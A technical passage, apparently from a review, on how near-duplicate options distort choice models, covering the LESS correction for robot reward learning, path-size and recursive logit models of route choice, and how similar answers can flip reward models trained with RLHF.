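In one example, a choice set contains one trajectory in a sparse region and ten identical ones in a dense region. A researcher starts with two equally likely hypotheses, that the sparse region is worth 1 more than the dense region or that it is worth 1 less. The table shows the probability the researcher assigns, after one demonstration, to the hypothesis that favors the region the person chose.

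| Region of the demonstration | LESS | Boltzmann model |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 0.73 | 0.86 |
| Dense | 0.73 | 0.55 |

The Boltzmann model treats a choice in the dense region as almost inevitable, since ten of the eleven trajectories are there, so the choice carries little information. It treats a choice in the sparse region as strong evidence of a preference. Both errors favor the conclusion that the person prefers the sparse region, and they accumulate. If an indifferent person gives ten demonstrations, five in each region, LESS leaves the researcher at even odds, while the Boltzmann model gives odds of nearly 3,000 to 1 that the person prefers the sparse region.

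The pattern is only a tendency. Bayesian inference depends on how a demonstrated trajectory's probability differs between hypotheses, so we cannot explain over-learning by saying that the Boltzmann model gives a sparse trajectory a higher or lower probability than LESS does. In the form P(ξ) ∝ q(ξ)·exp(r(ξ)), the factor q(ξ) for the demonstrated trajectory is the same under every hypothesis and cancels. The discount on all the other trajectories changes the inference by changing the normalizing sum.

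Adding a third region can reverse the error, so that the Boltzmann model learns too little from a sparse demonstration. Suppose the choice set includes one more isolated trajectory and the researcher compares two different hypotheses. In the first, the original sparse region and the dense region are both worth 1 and the new trajectory is worth 0. In the second, only the new trajectory is worth 1. When the person demonstrates the original sparse trajectory, the researcher's belief in the first hypothesis rises to 0.67 under LESS but only to 0.55 under the Boltzmann model. The first hypothesis also makes the crowded dense region attractive, so the Boltzmann model assigns most of the probability to that region and less to the trajectory the person chose. Whether the Boltzmann model over-learns from a sparse demonstration therefore depends on the rewards that the hypotheses assign to the other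 trajectories.

All these calculations assume that the robot measures similarity with the right features, and Bobu and colleagues include a test with missing features. Suppose one path goes left and two go right, and one of the right-hand paths passes over a laptop. A person who considers the three paths different but equally good chooses each a third of the time. A robot without a feature for the laptop treats the right-hand paths as duplicates and halves the weight of each. To explain why the person goes right two thirds of the time, it has to infer that the right-hand paths are better by ln 2, or about 0.69. The Boltzmann model would correctly infer equal rewards. A missing feature can therefore make the correction introduce an error as large as the one it was meant to remove.

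### Demonstrations to a robot arm

The last experiment used a real robot arm with seven joints. Twelve people demonstrated three tasks, one involving a laptop and another a person near the robot. Such an arm can make too many movements to list, so the inference has to use a random sample of trajectories as the choice set. Bobu and colleagues varied the sample size from 10 to 1,000 trajectories and examined how much the inferred beliefs depended on the sample. They measured this with the KL divergence, a standard way to quantify how far one probability distribution is from another.

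In the laptop task, LESS gave steadier results than the Boltzmann model when learning from one demonstration at a time with a small sample of trajectories, but the difference disappeared at 300 trajectories. This pattern did not hold in the human task, and when the researchers inferred a single reward from all the demonstrations together, the Boltzmann model was steadier.

LESS should improve on the Boltzmann model more when the sample of trajectories is small. Suppose trajectories come in two equally good and equally common types. A sample of ten will often contain six or seven of one type, and the Boltzmann model then gives that type a probability of 0.6 or 0.7. The typical error in this probability is 0.16. If LESS treats the members of each type as duplicates, it gives each type a probability of one half whenever the sample contains both. With 300 trajectories, the Boltzmann model's typical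 error falls to 0.03, so LESS can improve on it only slightly.

But this kind of error is only the part that comes from chance. If one type makes up 90 percent of the trajectories that the sampler produces, the Boltzmann model will settle on 0.9 as the sample grows, and that number reflects the sampler. So although the difference disappeared at 300 trajectories, this does not show that the two models' estimates matched by then, or that either model had learned what the demonstrators wanted.

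An advantage at small sample sizes does not show that LESS was more accurate. The true rewards of the 12 people were unknown, and a method that ignored the data and always returned the same answer would have been perfectly steady. The reversal after pooling may not reflect accuracy either. When many demonstrations count strongly, the belief may collapse onto a single candidate reward whatever the sample contains. This over-learning could make the Boltzmann model look steady, though the experiment does not establish that it happened. The arm study is useful evidence that LESS can reduce sensitivity to a small sample, but it does not show whether a robot that learned with LESS would do the tasks better.

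### Worthless neighbors count in full

LESS has a flaw in its density term D(ξ), which sums each neighbor's similarity but ignores how good the neighbor is. As a result, even a trajectory that nobody would ever choose reduces the probability of those near it.

Suppose A and B have equal rewards and nothing in common, so each has a probability of 0.50. Now add a worthless option C, whose reward is so low that its own probability is practically zero, and let C have a similarity of 0.5 with B and none with A. The density of B rises from 1 to 1.5, while that of A stays at 1. The new probability of A is

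P(A) = 1 / (1 + 1/1.5) = 0.60.

Adding C raised the probability of A, which violates regularity. LESS is therefore not a random utility model, and no distribution of tastes or errors in a population could produce its probabilities in general. With ten worthless neighbors like C around B instead of one, P(A) is 0.86.

The attribute rule obeys regularity, so the violation must come from the step that softens it. Suppose each option has its own attribute, valued at 1 for A and B and practically zero for C, and C also has B's attribute at half the intensity. Under the full attribute rule, a person picks A's attribute half the time and then chooses A. The other half, the person picks B's attribute, then chooses B two thirds of the time and C one third of the time. The shares are 1/2 for A, 1/3 for B and 1/6 for C. A's share has not risen, but the rule predicts that people will choose a worthless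 option one time in six merely because it resembles a good one. LESS avoids this odd prediction by counting only the probability of choosing each option through its own attribute. It discards C's 1/6 and rescales the rest, which raises A's share from 0.50 to 0.60.

People sometimes violate regularity, typically when an inferior decoy makes them more likely to choose the option it resembles. Female túngara frogs showed the same effect when they heard a poor call that resembled the target. LESS predicts the opposite, that the decoy will make the other option more likely to be chosen.

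Reward inference with LESS therefore overrates trajectories that are similar to bad ones. If a person ignores C and chooses A and B equally often, a researcher who fits LESS will infer that B is better than A by ln 1.5, or 0.41. The Boltzmann model would correctly find A and B equal, because a worthless option adds nothing to its denominator.

How often this matters depends on how sharply the reward changes. With a Gaussian kernel, two trajectories with a similarity of 0.5 are 1.18σ apart. If the reward is a weighted sum of features with moderate weights, it cannot fall very far over that distance, so the neighbors of a good trajectory will also be fairly good. The problem is more serious near obstacles, because a path that passes just beside a vase has neighbors that break it, and a random sample of arm movements may contain many such collisions. A researcher could remove the obviously bad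 trajectories before calculating the densities, but this requires knowing something about the reward, which the densities are supposed to help infer. Transport researchers have the same difficulty with absurdly long routes, and some of their models give unattractive neighbors less weight.

### What later robotics work has done instead

The LESS paper won the Best Paper Award at the 2020 conference on Human-Robot Interaction, according to its project page by Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), *Robot Models of Human Behavior*. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) lists LESS as a "two-staged choice model" among the alternatives to the Boltzmann model. However, the later robotics studies below do not test LESS on new data. Several, including some that share researchers with the LESS paper, keep the Boltzmann model and change something else.

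One such change is to estimate how reliably people choose. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues keep the Boltzmann formula but fit β separately for each kind of feedback, using a calibration phase in which people pursue a reward specified by the researcher. In simulations, fitting β led to better reward inference than setting it to 1, and overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it. In a user study with seven people, fitting β helped with demonstrations, which the interface made difficult, and did no harm with comparisons.

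However, a better β cannot solve the problem of near-duplicates. In the A, B, B' example, the rewards are equal, so every β gives each option a probability of one third. A lower β partly limits the damage by making the researcher less confident in the model's inferences, including the wrong ones. Ghosal and colleagues also found that fitting β did not help in simulations where the demonstrator was too optimistic about what would happen, which suggests that a single noise level cannot account for every systematic departure from the model.

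*The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) addresses such systematic departures by assigning probabilities to policies, which are complete rules for how to act, instead of to single trajectories. Suppose a robot already knows the reward and watches someone choose between two routes every day. The ordinary model treats the days as independent, so the person's first four choices don't change its prediction for the fifth. With a distribution over policies, the robot can learn that this person habitually takes a particular route. This method accounts for correlation between one person's repeated choices, while LESS accounts for the number of similar trajectories available for a single choice.

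The most recent example is *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), co-written by the first author of LESS. It studies people who attend to some features and neglect others when they teach a robot. It models demonstrations with the Boltzmann formula but gives each feature its own β, where a β of zero means that the person ignored that feature. The robot identifies which features the demonstrations covered badly, discards what it had inferred about those features, and asks the person to compare pairs of trajectories that differ in them. In simulations with few questions, this improved on a standard method of choosing questions by up to 30.8 percent.

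Bobu and colleagues designed LESS for the conditions that neglected features create. Two trajectories that differ only in an ignored feature are duplicates to the demonstrator, but the Boltzmann model still counts them separately. Using the Boltzmann model instead of LESS makes no difference to the comparison questions, since the two models give the same probabilities for pairs, but it could affect the initial belief that the robot forms from demonstrations. The simulations could not have revealed this effect, because the simulated demonstrators also followed the Boltzmann model. Their trajectories came from a bank of 50,000, which Merker and colleagues built by deforming each of 5,000 basic movements in ten random ways, so the bank probably contains many near-duplicates.

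Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling (2025), in *Rational Inverse Reasoning*, come closer to replacing LESS, though they have a different aim. Their robot watches one to three demonstrations and infers a small computer program that describes the person's goal. To score a candidate program, they split the person's behavior into two Boltzmann choices. The person first chooses a plan, such as putting a mug directly on a coaster or pulling the coaster closer first, and then chooses a trajectory that carries it out. The value of a plan depends on

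Z = the average of exp(−β₁ · cost) over trajectories sampled for that plan,

where trajectories that fail count as zero, and the probability of the plan is proportional to Z^(β₂/β₁). Here β₁ describes how carefully the person carries out a plan and β₂ how carefully the person chooses one.

This model is very nearly nested logit, with plans as the groups and β₂/β₁ as the dissimilarity parameter. However, nested logit adds up the exponentials in a group, while Zandonati and colleagues average them. Sampling ten times as many trajectories for a plan, or adding a copy of each one, leaves the average unchanged. The number of trajectories therefore has no effect on the model, even without a kernel or a bandwidth, but the model needs a planning system that can divide behavior into distinct plans.

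The model from Zandonati and colleagues accounts for how much room a plan leaves for error. If every trajectory for one plan succeeds, only one in ten succeeds for another, and the successful trajectories all cost the same, then with β₁ = β₂ the person chooses the first plan over the second with odds of 10 to 1. Zandonati and colleagues intend this, because they expect people to prefer plans they can carry out reliably over plans that work only with a lucky movement. Their argument points to a weakness in LESS, which treats the many similar neighbors of a wide route through open space as redundant copies. For a person with an unsteady hand, those neighbors may be a reason to choose the route, since a small slip leads to another acceptable path. Unless the robot has a feature for this margin of safety, LESS will remove part of a genuine preference along with the artifact of counting similar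 trajectories separately.

In experiments that included a real robot, the method raised the success rate over planning with a vision-language model alone by 34 percentage points after one demonstration and 28 points after three. Those baselines had no explicit model of rational choice, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from averaging over trajectories, and it provides little evidence about how LESS would have performed.

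Similarities can also be learned from people's judgments. Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *SIRL*, show people three trajectories and ask which two are most alike. They use the answers to train a representation of the features that people notice, and then learn the rewards of different people on different tasks from that representation. Distances in such a representation could replace the hand-chosen features and units that LESS depends on, but this would require collecting similarity judgments as well as demonstrations.

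## Overlapping routes and the similarity corrections of transport research

Transport researchers were correcting for near-duplicate trajectories more than two decades before LESS. A route through a road network is a trajectory, and two routes that share most of their roads are near-duplicates. Analysts record drivers' routes and infer what the drivers care about, such as travel time, turns and road type. *A tutorial on recursive models for analyzing and predicting path choice behavior* (Zimmermann and Frejinger, 2020) describes this as an inverse shortest-path problem with noisy data. The analyst infers the costs from the chosen routes, instead of finding the best route from known costs. A route's reward is the negative of its cost.

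Overlap is easier to measure on a road map than in the space of robot movements. The map divides every route into links, the stretches of road between junctions, and two routes either share a link or they don't, so the analyst needs no kernel or bandwidth. But the choice set is just as unmanageable. Fosgerau, Paulsen and Rasmussen (2021), in *A perturbed utility route choice model*, compare the number of loop-free routes through a large network to the number of atoms in the universe. Many analysts therefore generate a short list of plausible routes and treat it as the choice set. Zimmermann and Frejinger point out that this can bias the estimated costs, because the analyst has to assume some costs to generate the list.

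### C-logit and path-size logit

The two classic corrections keep the Boltzmann formula and subtract a penalty for overlap from each route's reward. Cascetta and colleagues introduced C-logit in 1996. Its penalty is a "commonality factor", which *Incorporating graph neural network into route choice model* (2025) describes as a way to account for overlap between routes. In a common form, the factor is

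CF(i) = ln Σ ( Lᵢⱼ / √(Lᵢ·Lⱼ) ), summing over every route j in the choice set, including i itself.

Lᵢ is the length of route i, and Lᵢⱼ is the length it shares with route j. The model subtracts b·CF(i) from the reward, and the analyst estimates the weight b from data. With b = 1, the model is LESS with shared road in place of the Gaussian kernel.

Path-size logit, which Ben-Akiva and Ramming proposed in 1998 and Ben-Akiva and Bierlaire developed in 1999, became more popular. Duncan, Watling and colleagues (2020), in *Path Size Logit Route Choice Models*, give the path-size term as

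PS(i) = Σ ( tₐ / c(i) ) · ( 1 / nₐ ), summing over every link a in route i.

Here tₐ is the cost of link a, c(i) is the cost of the whole route, and nₐ is the number of routes in the choice set that use the link. A route that shares nothing has a path size of 1, and each of n identical routes has a path size of 1/n. The choice probability is

P(i) ∝ PS(i)^b · exp(r(i)).

A small network in *A Recursive Logit Model with Choice Aversion* (Knies, Lorca and Melo, 2021) is a road version of the A, B, B' example. Route A is a single road of cost 2. Routes B and B' share a road of cost 1.9 and then split into separate roads of cost 0.1 each. All three routes cost the same, so the Boltzmann model gives each a probability of one third. B and B' each have a path size of 0.95/2 + 0.05 = 0.525. With b = 1, path-size logit gives A a probability of 1/(1 + 0.525 + 0.525), or 0.49, and C-logit also gives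 0.49.

If B and B' share a fraction s of their length, path-size logit gives P(A) = 1/(3 − s), the same as elimination by aspects with a shared weight of s. When the two routes coincide, path-size logit matches nested logit with a dissimilarity parameter of 1 − b. An estimate of b below 1 therefore means that overlapping routes still count partly as separate options. An estimate above 1 gives A more than half the choices, which makes little sense for routes that differ only in overlap.

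Path-size logit can also change the odds when only two routes are available, which LESS and C-logit cannot. Suppose a 10-minute route and a 15-minute route share 5 minutes of road. The shorter route has a path size of 0.75 and the longer one 0.83, because the shared road makes up a larger part of the shorter route. With b = 1, the correction multiplies the odds of taking the longer route by 1.11, even though there is no third route to justify a discount.

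### Absurd routes and their effect on good ones

Road networks contain many routes that nobody would take, and the plain path-size term counts each of them in full. Suppose A and B both take 10 minutes and share no roads, so each has a probability of 0.50. Then suppose we add a detour of several hours that uses half of B. The detour has a probability of practically zero, but it lowers the path size of B from 1 to 0.75, which raises the probability of A to 0.57 when b = 1. Nine such detours raise it to 0.65. This violates regularity, and LESS has the same flaw.

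If drivers ignore the detour and split evenly between A and B, an analyst who fits path-size logit with b = 1 will infer that B is better than A by 0.29. The estimate depends on which absurd routes the analyst's choice set contains. For this reason, Duncan and colleagues call the model's results extremely sensitive to the choice set.

Ramming's generalized path-size logit of 2002 gives costly neighbors less weight. When it calculates the path size of route i, a route k that shares a link counts as

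( c(i) / c(k) )^h

routes instead of one, where the analyst estimates h. With h = 3, a detour that costs ten times as much as B counts as a thousandth of a route, so A and B return to almost equal probabilities. But estimates of h in case studies tend to be very large, which creates a different problem. Duncan and colleagues consider two routes that cost 2 and 2.01 and share about half their length. At h = 400, their path sizes are about 0.94 and 0.56. A cost difference of half a percent has become a difference of 0.52 in reward.

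The weights also depend only on cost, while the model's choice probabilities depend on cost and distinctiveness together. A route can therefore be unpopular according to the model's own predictions and still penalize its neighbors heavily. Duncan and colleagues' adaptive path-size logit removes this inconsistency by weighting each neighbor by its choice probability relative to that of route i:

PS(i) = Σ ( tₐ / c(i) ) · ( P(i) / Σ P(k) ), where the inner sum runs over every route k that uses link a.

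The last fraction is route i's share of the predicted traffic on the link. A detour that nobody takes contributes no traffic and has no effect, and the model needs no extra parameter such as h. However, the path sizes and the probabilities now depend on each other, so a computer has to search for probabilities that the formula returns unchanged. Duncan and colleagues could not prove that the simplest version always has a solution. They therefore gave every listed route a tiny minimum probability, which guarantees a solution. Because the correction depends on the predicted choices, the adaptive model is not a random utility model.

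The adaptive version also predicts a stronger preference for the better of two near-duplicate routes. Suppose B and B' share 95 percent of their length, the analyst measures overlap by length, and B is better by 0.1 because it has fewer turns. Plain path-size logit gives B odds of 1.1 to 1 over B'. In the adaptive model with b = 1, B's larger share of the traffic on the common road reduces its own penalty and increases that of B', and the odds settle at about 2.5 to 1. Nested logit and probit also predict a stronger preference for B.

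A later paper, *A bounded path size route choice model excluding unrealistic routes* (Duncan, Watling and Connors, 2022), combines path size with a model that gives zero probability to any route whose travel cost exceeds a bound. *Identification of local detouredness and correlation effects* (Duncan, Rasmussen and colleagues) extends the exclusion to routes that are reasonable overall but contain a senseless detour.

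### Recursive logit and maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning

In 2013, Fosgerau, Frejinger and Karlström proposed recursive logit, which needs no list of routes. The driver chooses one link at a time, and at each junction considers both the next link and the expected value of continuing from it. If v(a|k) is the reward for taking link a after link k, the probability of that turn is

P(a | k) = exp( v(a|k) + V(a) ) / exp( V(k) ), where V(k) = ln Σ exp( v(a|k) + V(a) ).

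The sum is over all the links the driver could take next, and V is zero at the destination. V(k) is the log-sum value from nested logit, applied to all the remaining routes to the destination.

Multiplying these probabilities along a route shows what the model implies for whole routes. Each numerator contains exp(V) for the next link, which cancels the denominator of the following step. Only the first denominator remains, so

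P(route) = exp( total reward of its links ) / exp( V(start) ).

That is the Boltzmann model over every possible route, including routes with loops. Recursive logit therefore removes the need to list the routes but keeps IIA between them. In the three-route network, the road that leads to B and B' has a value of −2 + ln 2, because the driver expects to benefit from the later fork, while A has a value of −2. The driver takes the shared road with probability 2/3 and then each branch with probability 1/2, so each of the three routes has probability 1/3.

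Zimmermann and Frejinger explain that this model is equivalent to the maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning that Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008 and applied to taxi routes. That method finds the most spread-out distribution over trajectories that matches the average features of the demonstrations, which again makes a trajectory's probability proportional to the exponential of its reward. Ziebart's group and the transport researchers worked independently. Zimmermann and Frejinger note that Ziebart's group approximated V, while the transport researchers calculated it exactly by solving a system of linear equations. Findings about overlap in recursive logit therefore apply directly to one of the standard methods of reward learning.

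Recursive logit has a correction called Link Size, proposed by the model's inventors. It adds the expected traffic on each link to the reward as a feature with its own weight. Heavy expected traffic is a sign that many routes share the link.

### Nested recursive logit, choice aversion and perturbed utility

Mai, Fosgerau and Frejinger changed the noise instead. Their nested recursive logit of 2015 lets the scale of the random additions differ between links. If the scale is 1 at the start and μ at the fork between B and B', the fork adds only μ·ln 2 to the value of the shared road, and

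P(A) = 1 / (1 + 2^μ).

This is nested logit with μ as the dissimilarity parameter. Analysts model the scale as a function of a few link features instead of estimating it separately for each of thousands of links. According to *Estimation of Recursive Route Choice Models with Incomplete Trip Observations* (2022), these features have been travel time, Link Size and the number of outgoing links.

Knies and colleagues keep the noise independent and subtract κ·ln(n) from the value of reaching a junction with n exits, on the theory that people dislike having too many options. In the three-route network, κ = 0 gives each route a probability of one third, and κ = 1 gives A one half. If κ is large enough, the penalty can violate regularity, because closing one exit makes a junction so much more attractive that routes avoiding the junction lose traffic.

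The corrections in nested recursive logit and choice aversion depend on the forks that a driver will meet later, so they account for shared road only when it comes before a fork. If the three-route network is reversed, so that B and B' start on separate roads and then merge, the driver chooses among all three routes at the start and meets no later forks. Both models then go back to giving each route a probability of one third, although the routes overlap as much as before. Path size gives the same correction in either direction.

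Perturbed utility route choice avoids this asymmetry because it does not model turns in order. Fosgerau and colleagues start with all the travelers between two places and choose the share xₑ of them on each link e so as to maximize

Σ lₑ · ( uₑ·xₑ − F(xₑ) ), with F(x) = (1 + x)·ln(1 + x) − x.

Here lₑ is the link's length and uₑ is its reward per unit of length, which is always negative. At every junction, the share of travelers leaving must equal the share arriving. The first term favors links with less negative rewards, and the second spreads travelers over more of the network. Routes that share a link contribute to the same xₑ, so adding a second route along the same road does little to spread the traffic. The table compares the models on the three-route network.

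| Model | P(A) if the shared road comes first | P(A) if it comes last |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann model, recursive logit | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| C-logit, path-size logit (b = 1) | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Nested recursive logit (μ = 0.25 at the fork) | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| Choice aversion (κ = 1) | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Perturbed utility | 0.49 | 0.49 |

The perturbed utility model can also assign exactly zero travelers to a link, so an absurd detour gets no traffic and does not affect other routes. Fosgerau and colleagues proved that improving one route never raises the probability of another, so the model cannot violate regularity the way path-size logit can.

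The perturbed utility model also differs from path-size logit in how it predicts travelers will switch routes when a cost changes. Fosgerau and colleagues built a toy network in which two routes share their first half and a third is separate, then slightly raised the cost of the unshared part of one overlapping route. Under perturbed utility, the other overlapping route gained 19 percent and the separate route 5 percent. Under path-size logit, both gained 5.6 percent. The path-size term corrects the shares for overlap, but as long as the overlap stays the same, a change in cost still redistributes travelers as IIA requires. Fosgerau and colleagues tuned the logit models to match the flows from their own model, so the comparison illustrates how the models differ but does not test them against people's choices.

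### What the corrections changed on recorded trips

Several of these models have been tested on GPS records of car trips in Borlänge, Sweden, on a network of 7,459 links. Knies and colleagues used 1,832 of the trips to estimate recursive logit with and without two corrections. The table shows the average negative log-likelihood per trip (lower is better) and the estimated weights on travel time and on each additional link.

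| Model | Misfit per trip | Travel time | Each link | Link weight ÷ time weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive logit | 5.65 | −3.90 | −1.16 | 0.30 |
| With choice aversion | 5.63 | −3.74 | −0.94 | 0.25 |
| With Link Size | 4.87 | −3.93 | −1.25 | 0.32 |
| With both | 4.98 | −3.58 | −0.57 | 0.16 |

Link Size made the observed routes about 2.2 times as probable on average, while choice aversion made them only 2 percent more probable. But Link Size changed the estimated weight on travel time by less than 1 percent and the weight on each link by 8 percent, so a correction can greatly improve the fit while barely changing the reward inferred from drivers' choices.

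Combining the corrections changed the inferred reward. The ratio in the last column, which measures how much travel time a driver would accept to avoid one more link, fell by almost half. This is probably because choice aversion penalizes junctions with many exits, and each additional link usually brings another junction, so either weight can account for the same behavior. Drivers may also dislike complicated junctions, in which case the estimated κ partly reflects a real preference rather than a correction for similarity.

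The fit figures should be read with some caution. The model with both corrections fits worse than the Link Size model, even though it contains that model as a special case, so the optimizer probably stopped before finding the best fit. Knies and colleagues also tested predictions on trips left out of the estimation. On those trips, Link Size and choice aversion performed about equally well, despite the large gap between them in the table.

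Evidence for models that correlate the noise is mixed. *Equilibrium-Constrained Estimation of Recursive Logit Choice Models* (2025) states that nested recursive logit often fits better than recursive logit, but Duncan and colleagues cite several studies in which cross-nested logit tended to reduce to the Boltzmann model when estimated on routes. Routes in those networks did overlap, so either drivers treated overlapping routes as fairly separate or the correlation could not be detected from the data.

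Besides mishandling overlap, the Boltzmann model gives a two-hour route the same noise as a ten-minute one. Smits and colleagues examined 38,106 trips from a Dutch travel survey and found that the spread of reported travel times grows in proportion to the average time. They then compared twelve route choice models on synthetic data with realistic spreads and overlaps. Models that removed the shared road before comparing routes, and scaled the noise with the remaining difference, predicted choices in a second dataset better than the existing models.

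The largest dataset comes from Copenhagen, where Fosgerau and colleagues estimated the perturbed utility model, which needs only linear regression, on 1,337,096 trips between 8,046 pairs of places. A minute on a motorway had a weight of −0.35, compared with −0.57 on urban roads and −0.78 on rural ones, so drivers would accept more than two minutes on a motorway to avoid one on a rural road. With nine parameters, the model explained 94 percent of the variation in traffic between links, partly because the calculation starts from the observed number of trips between each pair of places. When the researchers estimated the model on half of the pairs and predicted the other half, the parameters were very similar and the predictions showed no problems. These results support the model as a whole but do not show how much its treatment of overlap contributed.

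Comparisons with deep inverse reinforcement learning suggest that a richer reward function can matter more than a correction for overlap. In *A deep inverse reinforcement learning approach to route choice modeling*, Zhao and Liang (2022) used 24,470 taxi trips on 712 links in Shanghai. They kept only trips of at least 15 links, because about 80 percent of shorter trips followed the shortest path and the models hardly differed on them. Their method uses neural networks to learn a reward that depends on the destination and other circumstances of the trip. In five-fold cross-validation, it predicted routes significantly better than path-size logit and recursive logit (p < 0.001), including for destinations absent from the training data.

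Even behavioral cloning, which copies drivers' turns without inferring any reward, significantly outperformed both logit models. Path-size logit came slightly closer to the real routes than recursive logit did, especially with little training data. Zhao and Liang attribute this difference to recursive logit's use of the same link rewards for every destination, so it may be unrelated to overlap. Path-size logit also chose among only five shortest paths per trip, and replacing its linear reward with a neural network made little difference. None of the new methods included an explicit correction for overlap, so the experiment did not test whether adding one would improve them further.

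Transport researchers still routinely use path-size logit. In *Modeling E-Bike Route Choice in Washington, DC*, Qian, Yin and colleagues (2026) applied it to 89,259 shared e-bike trips and found that bicycle lanes attract riders much more strongly along major roads than along minor ones. City planners use such estimates to decide where to build bicycle lanes.

*Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (Tran, Bui and Mai, 2026), a review of the field, is mainly concerned with whether these estimates measure preferences. It confirms that recursive logit and maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning share the same equations, but warns that a model can match observed paths without recovering what travelers want. It also distinguishes several kinds of correlation that researchers often treat as one. Shared roads correlate the rewards of whole routes, a driver's lasting habits correlate that driver's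 trips, and congestion makes one driver's choice depend on another's. A neural network can improve predictions without separating these correlations, but each has different consequences when the road network changes.

Tran and colleagues therefore ask researchers to state which correlation a model represents and which test of substitution would distinguish it from a model with independent noise. A road closure would be such a test, like the withdrawal of the blue buses in the commuting example. According to the review, transport research still has little evidence from real interventions like these, or from models estimated in one network and applied in another.

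## Near-duplicate answers in feedback on language models

A written answer can have many near-duplicates. If ten of its words each have one interchangeable synonym, there are 1,024 versions that mean the same thing. Developers usually collect feedback on answers a language model generated for the same prompt, and many of those answers repeat each other in slightly different words.

The standard procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers fit a reward model to people's picks, then train the language model further to make high-reward answers more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Most datasets consist of pairs of answers. Longer lists arise when, for example, a language model suggests several replies to a support agent and the agent sends one of them.

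### When the less popular kind of answer gets the higher reward

*RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) appears to be the first paper to show how near-duplicates affect this procedure. In its simplest example, a language model guesses someone's favorite pet, and the possible answers are "dog", "cat" and "feline". This has the same structure as the A, B, B' example, since adding "feline" should not make anyone less likely to choose "dog".

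The error matters more when one kind of answer is more popular than the other. Suppose 60 percent of annotators want one kind of political commentary, 40 percent want another, and nobody cares which of two answers of the same kind they get. Each query offers two answers of the popular kind and one of the other. The majority splits evenly between its two answers, so the three answers get 30, 30 and 40 percent of the choices. A Boltzmann fit gives the less popular kind a higher reward, by ln(4/3), or about 0.29. If each query had offered one answer of each kind, the same annotators would have split 60 to 40, and the fit would have given the popular kind the higher reward, by ln 1.5, or about 0.41.

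The next stage of training can magnify a reward gap of 0.29. In the standard formula, the new probability of an answer is proportional to its original probability times exp(r/τ), where r is the reward and τ is the strength of the penalty for departing from the original model. If the original model gives the popular kind of answer 80 percent of the time and τ is 0.1, that share falls to 18 percent. In the version that Xu and colleagues analyze, the penalty has less effect as the dataset grows, so with enough data the trained model almost always gives the less popular kind.

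They proved when this happens in general. Let p be the share of people who want the popular kind, q the probability that the language model generates that kind, and n the number of answers in a query. With three or more answers per query and unlimited data, training favors the wrong kind if

p < (q − qⁿ) / (1 − qⁿ − (1 − q)ⁿ).

The right-hand side is the average share of popular-kind answers in queries that contain both kinds. If the two kinds had equal rewards, the Boltzmann model would predict that people pick the popular kind in proportion to its share of the answers. When people pick it less often than that, the fitted reward for the popular kind is lower than for the other kind. The table shows the threshold for a language model that generates the popular kind 80 percent of the time.

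| Answers per query | Support the popular kind needs to avoid the failure |
|---|---|
| 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 60% |
| 4 | 66% |
| 5 | 70% |
| Very many | 80% |

A language model that tends to give the popular kind of answer makes the failure more likely, because it fills the lists with near-duplicates that split the vote. Xu and colleagues simulated a population with 60 percent support and a language model with q = 0.8. Training on pairs, with enough data, produced models that consistently gave the popular kind of answer, but training on larger choice sets produced models that consistently gave the other kind. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on people's picks without a separate reward model, fails under the same condition because it uses the same choice formula.

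### The experiment with two and four answers

Xu and colleagues then trained a real reward model, built on a small version of Google's PaLM 2, on answers to the question "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" They sampled short answers from GPT-3.5 and more informative ones from GPT-4. They made two training sets of 800 queries each. Each query in the first set had one answer from each model, while each query in the second had one from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4. GPT-4 also simulated the annotators, with instructions to prefer a concise answer 30 percent of the time and an informative one 70 percent. In both training sets, it picked a GPT-4 answer in about 70 percent of queries.

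On 1,000 test pairs, the reward model trained on pairs agreed with the simulated annotators about 70 percent of the time. The one trained on sets of four answers agreed less than 50 percent of the time, worse than guessing, and tended to give GPT-3.5's answers the higher score.

Simple arithmetic predicts this reversal. The GPT-3.5 answer received 30 percent of the picks and each GPT-4 answer about 23 percent, so a Boltzmann fit gives GPT-3.5 a reward about 0.25 higher. With three GPT-4 answers per query, the fit ranks GPT-4 first only if those answers together receive more than 75 percent of the picks, and the 70 percent used in the experiment was just below that threshold. The experiment used one prompt and simulated annotators, although Xu and colleagues report similar results for other prompts. It therefore shows that the failure can occur in a real reward model, but not how often it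 occurs in practice. Although the reward model had the full text of every answer, its training did not account for the similarity among the GPT-4 answers, because the model scores each answer separately and the Boltzmann formula has no term for similarity.

### Why pairs escape, and two methods that fail on them

With two answers per query, the threshold is 50 percent regardless of what the language model tends to generate, so the kind of answer the majority prefers always ranks higher. When the two answers are of different kinds, neither has a duplicate to split its vote, and when they are of the same kind, the choice between them is random and does not affect the estimated gap between kinds.

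Xu and colleagues suggest converting each pick from a list into several pairwise choices, which they think might be more robust. In their example of three answers, the conversion makes no difference if it records the chosen answer as beating each of the others. The less popular answer then beats a given popular one in 40 percent of queries and loses to it in 30 percent, which again gives a gap of ln(4/3). Complete rankings solve the problem, because everyone in the majority ranks both popular answers above the less popular one, so each popular answer beats it 60 to 40. Tang and Feng note that the developers of InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with RLHF, collected rankings of several answers and converted them into all possible pairs.

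Two other training methods fail even on ordinary pairs. Inclusive learning is meant to make a language model reflect the range of preferences in a population, so in the example above, it should give the popular kind of answer 60 percent of the time. It treats the logarithm of an answer's probability under the language model as that answer's reward. To match a 60 to 40 split, the model must make each popular answer 1.5 times as probable as each answer of the other kind. If there are 10 possible answers of the popular kind and N of the other, the total probability of the popular kind is

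15 / (15 + N).

This is the intended 60 percent when N is 10, but falls to 13 percent when N is 100 and 1.5 percent when N is 1,000. The second method, sequence likelihood calibration, fails for a similar reason. It trains the language model to make the preferred answer more probable than the rejected one by a set margin. Xu and colleagues expect both methods to favor long answers, since there are many more ways to word a thousand-word explanation than a ten-word one. DPO avoids this problem on pairs because it compares each answer's probability with its probability under the original model. The original model already divides its probability among the paraphrases, so the number of paraphrases cancels out.

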